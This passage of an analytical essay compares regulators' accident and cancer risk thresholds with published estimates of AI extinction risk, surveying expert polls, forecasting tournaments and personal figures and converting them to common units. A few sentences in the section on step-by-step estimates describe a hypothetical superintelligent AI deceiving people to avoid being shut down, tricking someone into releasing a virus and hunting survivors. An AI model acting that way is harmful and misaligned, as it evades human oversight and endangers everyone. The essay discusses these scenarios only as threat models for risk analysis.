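The 1986 statement includes a fourth number, one in a million per reactor-year, as a guideline for "a large release". NRC staff spent years trying to define the phrase, but gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1997 they proposed replacing it with the figure of 1 in 100,000 for early releases. The commissioners declined in 2001 to revise the policy statement, so it still contains the older number.

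The accident frequencies are per reactor, so a country with many reactors should expect more accidents. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, defended the core-damage figure by arguing that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would then happen about once in several decades across the whole industry. The industry could tolerate that rate because a damaged core usually stays inside its containment and the other reactors keep running, so the same argument could not justify a limit on extinction.

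### The UK's three regions

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions. It regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity, and those in the bottom region as "broadly acceptable". In the middle region, people may run a risk in return for its benefits, but whoever creates it must make it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). HSE can favour safety by requiring a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

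The boundaries come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. When the public has to bear a risk for the benefit of society, the unacceptable region starts at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For workers it starts at 1 in 1,000. The broadly acceptable region starts at one in a million per year for both groups. Because that figure is annual, it allows about 70 times the lifetime risk of the one-in-a-million cancer threshold.

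HSE regards these figures as guidelines. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals, HSE had already set out the three regions in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. By then regulators were also applying the approach to other major industries, although HSE pointed out that the limits were not exactly the same everywhere, since some hazards are arguably easier to accept than others. Actual risks are usually far below the upper limits. In the late 1990s, British miners and quarry workers had a 1 in 14,564 chance of dying at work each year, and the average person's annual risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million.

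The gas figure is in the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still enforced gas safety firmly because accidents worried the public, particularly when landlords had skipped cheap safety checks in homes that they often rented to young people. Under the UK scheme, a low risk figure makes further action less likely but does not rule it out, whereas a US regulator that applies a de minimis threshold may take no further action.

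HSE is also stricter about hazards that people can still avoid. When a developer wants to build houses near a chemical plant, HSE advises against a significant development if the risk to a resident would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. It reasons that refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing estate safe. Hubinger worries about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so the stricter limit is arguably the closer match, although giving up advanced AI would cost far more than giving up a housing estate.

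Ziosi and colleagues describe the UK nuclear limits as 1 in 10,000 and one in a million "per plant-year". This is incorrect, because HSE defines both as an individual's risk of death per year. If 10,000 people living near a plant each faced the limit of 1 in 10,000, the plant would kill about one of them every year. If the limit applied to fatal accidents per plant, a plant at the limit would have about one such accident every 10,000 years.

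For extinction the two readings give the same number, because a single event kills everyone. Someone applying the UK limit to AI would still have to decide whether the hazardous activity is one company's work or the whole industry's. Five companies that each imposed a risk at the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would together expose everyone to about five times the limit.

The US version of ALARP requires nuclear operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed abolishing this rule, after President Trump ordered it to reconsider the rule. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) quotes the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the agency was "not lowering the bar on our safety standards". Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists,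 replied that the change would let workers and the public receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money".

The president had also told the NRC to consider fixed limits in place of the assumption that every dose carries some risk. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC declined to name a categorically safe dose because the scientific evidence did not support one. The proposal concerns radiation doses and does not change the 1986 accident goals. A separate NRC rule, which the commission affirmed in March 2026, offers developers of new reactors a voluntary route to a licence that relies much more on risk assessment. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants under this rule propose their own risk measures and objectives.

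### Lower frequencies for higher death tolls

The NRC's health objectives, like other limits on individual risk, do not depend on how many people are exposed. Its advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that this was true even of the cancer objective, which the NRC had described as a limit on risk to a population. A reactor near a city can therefore meet the same objectives as one in a desert, although an accident near the city would kill far more people.

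A *societal risk criterion* limits how often accidents may kill a given number of people at once. Regulators usually draw it as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people up the side. Dutch planners long used one for factories that handle dangerous substances:

F = 10⁻³ / N²

Here F is the highest allowed frequency per year. For accidents that kill 10 or more people, F is 10⁻³ / 100, which is 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000 years. For 100 or more deaths, it is 10⁻³ / 10,000, or once in 10 million years. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the allowed frequency falls a hundredfold. The Dutch treated the line as a guide value, and local authorities could approve a plant that exceeded it if they justified the decision.

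HSE has only one point of this kind. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where oil and chemical installations stood close to homes. After improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE adopted that level as its limit. Analysts commonly extend the point into a line by keeping the expected number of deaths constant, so the maximum frequency for an accident killing ten times as many people is a tenth as high.

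The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the western states, also uses a constant threshold for expected deaths. Its guideline is one expected death per thousand years for each dam, and the case for making a dam safer grows stronger as expected deaths rise above that level.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch factories | UK industrial sites (extended) | US dams |
|---|---|---|---|
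| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

In the UK and US columns, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill ten people each. In the Dutch column it counts for much more, because the limit allows fewer expected deaths from bigger accidents.

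In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee suggested a mild version of the Dutch approach as a starting point for discussion. The proposal raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2 before comparing it with a limit, so 10 deaths would count as about 16, and 1,000 deaths as about 4,000. The committee wanted to give plant owners a reason to reduce the size of the worst accidents as well as their frequency. The 1986 policy statement does not include this weighting or any limit that depends on the size of the death toll.

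### A limit for an event that kills everyone

None of these regulators has set a limit for an event that kills all of humanity, but some of their rules imply one if you put in 8 billion deaths. The FAA's collective limit for rocket launches does so most directly, because it limits expected casualties and applies to accidents of any size. A launch with a one-in-80-trillion chance of killing everyone would reach the limit of one in 10,000 expected casualties. The guideline for dams gives 1 in 8 trillion a year, the extended UK line gives 1 in 800 billion, and the Dutch formula gives less than one in 10²².

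These answers are not much use as thresholds, because nobody could show that a new technology was that safe, and the regulators were thinking about accidents that kill tens or thousands of people. HSE says that its Canvey Island figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending the figure to 8 billion deaths multiplies the toll by 160 million. On all of the lines, though, the allowed frequency falls at least in proportion as the number of deaths rises.

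Limits on individual risk avoid this problem because they concern only each person's chance of death, however many others die. Applying the UK's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to AI extinction therefore doesn't require extending a curve. The choice is lenient, though, because it gives no weight to everyone else's deaths.

Regulators have treated very rare disasters in two opposite ways. One approach, which US agencies have often used for floods and other natural hazards, is to design defences for an event of a chosen size and ignore anything rarer. Adler's example is the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Someone who applied that approach to AI could ignore a small enough chance of extinction.

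HSE, by contrast, criticises decisions based only on costs and benefits because some risks are unacceptable when "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". This is the closest any of these schemes comes to an extinction limit, but it includes no number. If it covers extinction, HSE would have to forbid any activity with even the slightest chance of killing everyone. The passage gives no example of such a risk, and the outright bans HSE describes elsewhere in the document concern much smaller dangers, such as lead glazes in potteries and a dye chemical that causes cancer.

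## Choosing an estimate of AI extinction risk

Regulators publish numerical risk thresholds in rules and guidelines, but no agency publishes a probability that AI will kill everyone. Anyone comparing these thresholds with AI extinction risk has to choose among estimates from researchers, forecasters and company executives, who used very different methods. The estimates range from about 0.005% to more than 99%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

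### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted survey figures come from the research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace surveyed published machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. They were 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted, according to its *FAQ* on methods.

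The main question was about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half the respondents got this wording, with no time limit, and their median answer was 5%. Another quarter got the same question limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. The rest estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

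Those answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should have held much the same opinions. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts warns that experts' predictions often differ across wordings and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

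AI Impacts collected the next survey wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the results. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. The median answer to the question with no time limit rose from 5% to 10%.

Opinion probably moved less than that doubling suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would have fallen below 10% if two more people in every hundred had given a lower number. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, which makes a median jump from one round number to the next.

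Individual researchers disagree far more than the medians suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In the 2024 wave, about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how AI Impacts framed the question and links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Another concern is that researchers who fear AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that its invitations did not mention risk and that about 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. This makes it unlikely that people already worried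 about AI produced the result, but respondents who have barely considered the question may not have much expertise on it.

The survey team thinks the 2024 sample also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who are among the people closest to the technology, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to build the sample.

The bigger problem for a comparison with regulated risks is that the question covers disempowerment as well as death. AI Impacts chose the broader wording because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

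People often leave out the disempowerment part of the question when they cite the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the mean answer to the 100-year question, 14.4%, an "extinction risk". In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

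Other polls concern outcomes even further from extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, or a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

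Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the AI Impacts question, three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, some respondents thought the risk was low, and others said too little was known to give a figure.

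Asking language models for an estimate doesn't help. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 of them, and their median answer was 10%, with far less spread than among the researchers. He thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including the published surveys. Treating the models' agreement as further evidence would therefore probably count the same surveys twice.

### Forecasting tournaments

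In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a months-long tournament that asked about human extinction by a fixed date. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 people. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and could revise them. FRI paid for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results.

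| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely.

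These questions fit a regulator's threshold better than the AI Impacts question does, because they concern deaths and have a deadline. Their main weakness is that participants answered them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Participants underestimated the AI progress that followed. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. This error doesn't show that the extinction forecasts are wrong, but someone who expects slow progress has one more reason to expect no catastrophe.

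FRI has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions from May and June 2026, when the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. Experts gave one answer for a world in which AI progress was slow up to 2030 and AI remained a capable assistant to human workers, and another for a world of rapid progress, in which AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

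| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

None of these figures is an extinction estimate, but we can derive a rough one from the 2022 tournament, where the AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this size. Applying that ratio would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.5% if progress is slow and 2.5% if it is rapid. This assumes the ratio has not changed since 2022, which we cannot check.

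The figures also depend on how fast AI progresses, so quoting only the 10% leaves out part of the forecast. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and rapid progress had a one-in-four chance, the overall estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2100 would be (0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%), or 4%.

### Why forecasters and researchers differ

Part of the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the surveys' 5% or 10% comes from differences in the questions. The surveyed researchers could count disempowerment as well as extinction, and most were given no deadline. These differences can't explain the whole gap, because the AI experts in the tournament answered the same question as the superforecasters and still gave an estimate eight times higher.

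Each group's estimates may also be biased in one direction. People who fear that AI will kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so they are overrepresented on panels of AI risk experts. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections and economic statistics. Assuming that little will change works well on such questions, but nobody knows whether it works for a technology with no precedent.

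A lack of discussion is a less likely explanation for the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI's follow-up to the tournament, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to read and argue for weeks. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance that an AI catastrophe would end or permanently cripple humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Very little of the gap came from disagreement about the next few years. The two groups were much closer on the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a broad set of very bad AI outcomes a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. The sceptics largely thought that such changes would take far longer than the worried participants did.

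Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel suggest that forecasters aren't simply complacent. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters were, if anything, more worried than experts about these smaller disasters.

People also give very different estimates depending on the format they are asked to use. Karger and colleagues told one group of respondents about some unlikely events, including the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". This group's answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Many people asked for a percentage may consider only whole numbers, and so overlook anything between 0% and 1%.

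AI Impacts doubts that the effect of the answer format undermines its survey. It argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. One would also expect researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI to have corrected such a mistake, but their answers were similar to or slightly higher than the rest. AI Impacts adds that the effect comes from a single experiment and that nobody knows which format gives the more reliable answer. These are reasonable replies, though they don't show that 5% is right. The experiment matters here because comparing AI with a one-in-a-million threshold also prompts people to think about AI alongside very unlikely events, so the same person might give a much lower estimate after reading about pesticides than before.

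### Estimates built from steps

Instead of asking for a single number, some writers break extinction into stages. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false, and they describe four ways that could happen:

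- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Governments ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect dangerous systems and switch them off.

To get a probability of doom, you estimate the chance that each of these four fails, assuming the earlier ones have already failed, and multiply the chances together. If each chance is 50%, the result is about 6%. If each is 10%, the result is 0.01%, and if each is 90%, it is about 66%.

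The method shows where two people disagree. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has to be confident in all four protections, and may realise they don't expect a worldwide ban. But the four inputs are guesses, and small changes to each can together change the result a lot. The protections may also fail together. A government that can't organise a ban may be no better at organising the monitoring needed to switch a system off, so the estimated chances of the later protections failing should probably be higher than if each were considered alone.

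Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested the claim another way in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. In each case they started from the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively cause extinction, and looked for evidence against it.

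The RAND team found extinction very hard to achieve. A full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Vermeer has pointed out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. To kill everyone, an AI system would need to keep that aim, control physical machinery, operate without human maintenance, and deceive people long enough to avoid being stopped. The team could not rule extinction out, though, and gave no probability.

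*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point, arguing that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. People live in many places and circumstances, so even a very large catastrophe doesn't automatically kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, raises the practical objection that building a virus takes exact ingredients in an exact order, and one piece out of place ruins the whole thing.

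People who expect extinction answer that a superintelligent system would be a persistent opponent. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, finds it easy to imagine such a system tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. Unlike a virus or a bomb, a system that had killed most of humanity could also hunt the survivors. Leaving out this possibility is the main gap in analyses that consider one weapon at a time. The RAND work is still a good reason to put the chance of literal extinction well below the chance of losing control, but it doesn't establish how far below.

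### Estimates from past cases

A reference-class estimate is based on how often similar things have happened, not on the details of AI. Suppose someone counts 200 major technologies, none of which has killed everyone. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of bad outcomes and two to the number of cases, so the chance for the next technology is 1/202, or about 0.5%. Counting 20,000 smaller inventions instead gives 1/20,002, or about 0.005%. The estimate changes by a factor of about 100 depending on what counts as similar, even though the history is the same.

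The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has considered several reference classes for AI, and the mean for one of them is about 0.005%. Such estimates are a useful check on vivid stories, because past technologies that frightened people did not end the world, but they have two problems. Only survivors can keep records, so the historical record would contain no human extinctions even if the danger had been considerable. And if AI becomes more capable than people, the closest comparison may be one species displacing another, which has happened many times, rather than the invention of the steam engine.

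### Figures from named people

The numbers that reach the news are mostly personal judgements. Some of the recent ones come from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that works on AI risk. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the twelve current and former laboratory employees it interviewed through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number of them come from safety teams. Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two of the highest figures with the conditions attached to them, and Axios reports several of the others.

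| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | All humans die | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
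| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | p(doom), meaning undefined | None |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom), meaning undefined | None |

Only Hubinger's figure specifies a clear outcome and a period and doesn't depend on a further condition. Amodei's 25% could include a dictatorship or a war that most people survive. Irving's 50% has no period, so it could cover ten years or a thousand. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies fail to act. Turning it into an unconditional forecast requires multiplying it by the probability that its condition holds, then adding the risk that remains if it doesn't. Given a 50% chance of no regulation or slowdown, Williams's figure would contribute 35 percentage points.

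Some predictions of extinction are conditional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence. Soares told Scripps News that he means literally everyone, "the last human drawing the last breath". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Axios, Christiano added that "most people could die" if humans permanently lost control of superintelligence. He gave no probability, and he was describing the deaths of most people rather than extinction.

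One person's estimate can also vary. News reports put Geoffrey Hinton's at 10% to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50%. He has said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he lowers it to allow for the views of others who know the field. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the odds that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years. He has also called such numbers a wild guess and a gut feeling. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same methods, agrees that any figure is a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios.

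Hinton's and LeCun's remarks are a reason to read personal estimates as expressions of how worried someone is. A person who says 10% has ruled out "almost certainly fine" and "almost certainly doomed", but probably could not defend 10% over 5% or 20%. This imprecision matters less when comparing the estimates with regulators' thresholds, because even 5% is far above one in a million.

### Four figures for the calculation

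No single estimate of AI extinction risk should represent all of them, so the calculation needs a range. The low figure is Freitas-Groff's 0.005%. Comparing it with a regulator's threshold requires a time period, and the simplest assumption is that the estimate covers a lifetime.

The superforecasters' 0.38% has the clearest definition of extinction and a fixed end date. AI Impacts' newest survey median is 10%, but that question had no time limit, so nobody can convert it to an annual risk. The 2023 median of 5% is older but can be converted because it covers the next 100 years. It probably overstates the risk of death, because it includes disempowerment, and it may understate researchers' present concern.

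Hubinger's figure, rounded to 10%, is the high end. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes that he said more than 10%, so the rounded figure slightly understates his claim. Some people have given higher personal estimates, but these either don't specify a time period or depend on a condition.

| Estimate | Probability | In words | Outcome | Period |
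|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class (Freitas-Groff) | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 | Extinction | A lifetime, by assumption |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 in 263 | Extinction | To 2100 |
| AI researchers' median, 2023 | 5% | 1 in 20 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years |
| Personal figure (Hubinger) | 10% | 1 in 10 | Extinction | 10 years |

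## Converting both numbers to the same units

Dividing an AI extinction probability by a regulator's limit can easily give an answer that is wrong by a factor of a hundred if the two numbers are in different units. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, the AI researchers' median of 5% covers a hundred years, and the best-known cancer threshold covers a lifetime. Some limits apply to a single factory, while most AI estimates cover a whole industry. A fair comparison requires matching the period, the outcome and the source of the risk, and checking whether each number counts only added risk and what kind of probability it is.

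### The period

Suppose a hazard has the same chance, *a*, of killing a person in every year. The person survives one year with probability 1 − *a*, and survives *T* years with probability (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *T* times. If an estimate puts the chance of death over the whole period at *P*, the chance of survival is 1 − *P*. Setting the two equal and solving for *a* gives the conversion formula:

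annual risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covered the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The formula gives 1 − 0.9962^(1/78) = 0.000049, or about 5 in 100,000 a year. Dividing 0.38% by 78 gives almost the same answer because the probability is small. Division is inaccurate for large probabilities over short periods. Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years, which assumes no regulation or slowdown, converts to 33% a year, while dividing by three gives only 23%.

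| Estimate | Probability and period | Per year | Over a 70-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class (Freitas-Groff) | 0.005% over a lifetime, by assumption | 7 in 10 million | 0.005% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% over 78 years | 5 in 100,000 | 0.34% |
| AI researchers' median, 2023 | 5% over 100 years | 5 in 10,000 | 3.5% |
| Hubinger | 10% over 10 years | 1 in 95 | At least 10% |

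Regulators' limits also need to be converted to annual risks. The lifetime cancer threshold is equivalent to about 1.4 in 100 million a year, about 70 times stricter than the UK's annual "broadly acceptable" level.

The annual risk depends on the period used to calculate it. The body of the Los Angeles Times article says that Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10% "within the next decade", but the summary above it says "this decade". If he had meant by the end of 2030, just over four years away, the annual risk would be about 2.4%, more than double the figure in the table.

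The newest survey median of 10%, which Portfolio reports, has no time period, so its annual equivalent depends on a guess. If the respondents had a century in mind, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the UK's upper limit for the public, but if they meant a thousand years, it would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is right at the limit.

### The outcome

Regulators' limits concern death or cancer, so an estimate that also covers other disasters has to be multiplied by the share of its probability that comes from extinction. Nobody knows that share for the researchers' 5% estimate, which includes permanent disempowerment. If the share is a half, the probability of extinction is 2.5%, and if it is a tenth, the probability is 0.5%.

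The effect of counting only literal extinction depends on the limit. The researchers' figure is about five times the UK's upper limit, so the extinction portion would fall below that limit if it were less than about a fifth of the total. Many people who worry mainly about loss of control would find a share that low plausible. To fall below the cancer threshold, the share would have to be under 1 in 35,000.

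Counting AI disasters that leave some survivors raises each person's estimated risk of death. The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. The remaining 1.72% covers disasters with some survivors. These would add 0.17 percentage points to each person's risk if each killed only a tenth of humanity, and almost the full 1.72 points if each killed nearly everybody.

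By the superforecasters' estimates, a person's risk of dying in a very large AI disaster is between about 0.55% and 2.1%. Per year, that is 0.7 to 2.7 times the UK's upper limit. The calculation is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other, but it shows that the superforecasters' extinction estimate alone understates a person's risk, possibly by a factor of five.

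The cancer threshold also needs converting, because it counts cancers rather than deaths. If half of those cancers were fatal, the threshold would correspond to a death risk of one in two million, and every ratio calculated against it would double.

### One source or the whole industry

Limits usually apply to one source of risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over regulating Britain's nuclear sites from HSE, states its targets per site. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a person outside a site should face no more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year from accidents there.

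Regulators can define a single source of risk broadly. For its limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people, HSE counts all the chemical manufacturing and storage units that one company controls in one place as a single activity. A cross-country pipeline or a railway line also counts as one. The closest equivalent in AI is probably everything one company develops.

The AI estimates, by contrast, cover all developers combined. If five companies contribute equally to the risk, the researchers' estimate of 5 in 10,000 a year becomes about 1 in 10,000 for each company, almost exactly the UK's upper limit. Hubinger's estimate becomes about 1 in 500 a year for each company, or 21 times the limit. Under his estimate, the risk would have to be split equally among 105 companies for each to be at the limit.

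Dividing the risk like this can let a company avoid any limit. It could count each new model separately, release ten a year, and assign a tenth of its risk to each. HSE's definition prevents the same approach at a chemical plant, where the owner cannot treat each storage tank as a separate hazard.

In chemical regulation, it matters whether a limit protects the most exposed person or the average person, but both face the same risk from AI extinction because it would kill everyone.

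### Simple and incremental probability

Adler distinguishes two meanings of the risk from a hazard. A *simple probability* is the chance of an outcome, such as the chance that a particular waste dump causes John Smith's death. An *incremental probability* is the difference between two simple probabilities. In Adler's example, Jim's chance of getting cancer is 0.01 if he avoids a toxin and 0.0101 if he is exposed to it, so the incremental probability is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

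US cancer limits usually apply to the increase in a person's risk, while AI estimates give the total probability of an event. Hubinger's 10% is the chance that AI kills everyone, including people who would have died within the decade anyway. Subtracting the deaths that would have happened anyway makes little difference over a single year. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so about 99 of every 100 people killed would otherwise have lived through that year. Annual figures also avoid a problem with lifetime figures, where the subtraction makes no sense because everyone eventually dies and no hazard can raise that probability.

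A risk of one in a million a year increases the background risk of death by a ten-thousandth. Hubinger's estimate of 1 in 95 a year is about as large as the risk from all other causes of death combined.

A harder question is whether to count deaths that AI would prevent. If AI speeds up medical research, a person's overall chance of dying might fall despite the added risk from AI. To cancel out the researchers' figure of 5 in 10,000 a year, AI would have to reduce deaths from all other causes by about 5 percent. Cancelling the superforecasters' figure would take a reduction of 0.5 percent. Prevented deaths could not cancel Hubinger's figure, because eliminating every other cause of death would lower the average risk by only 1 in 100 a year.

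Regulators do not subtract a hazard's benefits from its risk before applying a limit. HSE points out that electricity kills about one person in a million each year and saves many more lives, but HSE still records the risk as one in a million. Someone who subtracts the lives AI might save before comparing its risk with the UK's upper limit therefore counts a benefit that HSE would exclude.

For a single company, the increment also depends on what its rivals would do. Suppose five companies together create a 10% risk, and that if one withdrew, the others would speed up, so the total would fall only to 9%. The company's simple share might be two percentage points, but its increment is one. A company more careful than its rivals could even argue that its increment is negative, because withdrawing would raise the total.

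A factory can rarely argue that the same people would face the same risk if it closed, because a competitor that took over its customers would pollute somewhere else. An AI company can make that argument, because the risk of extinction falls on the same people whichever company creates it. Regulators measure the risk a source adds compared with its absence. For AI, the simplest equivalent of that absence is a world in which nobody builds the dangerous systems. The ratios below use that comparison, which suits a government deciding about the whole industry better than a company deciding whether to leave it.

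### Frequencies, upper bounds and degrees of belief

Two probabilities in the same units can rest on very different evidence. Some are frequencies, such as HSE's figure for domestic gas, which is an average of actual deaths over five years and the whole population. Statisticians can check such a figure by recounting the deaths.

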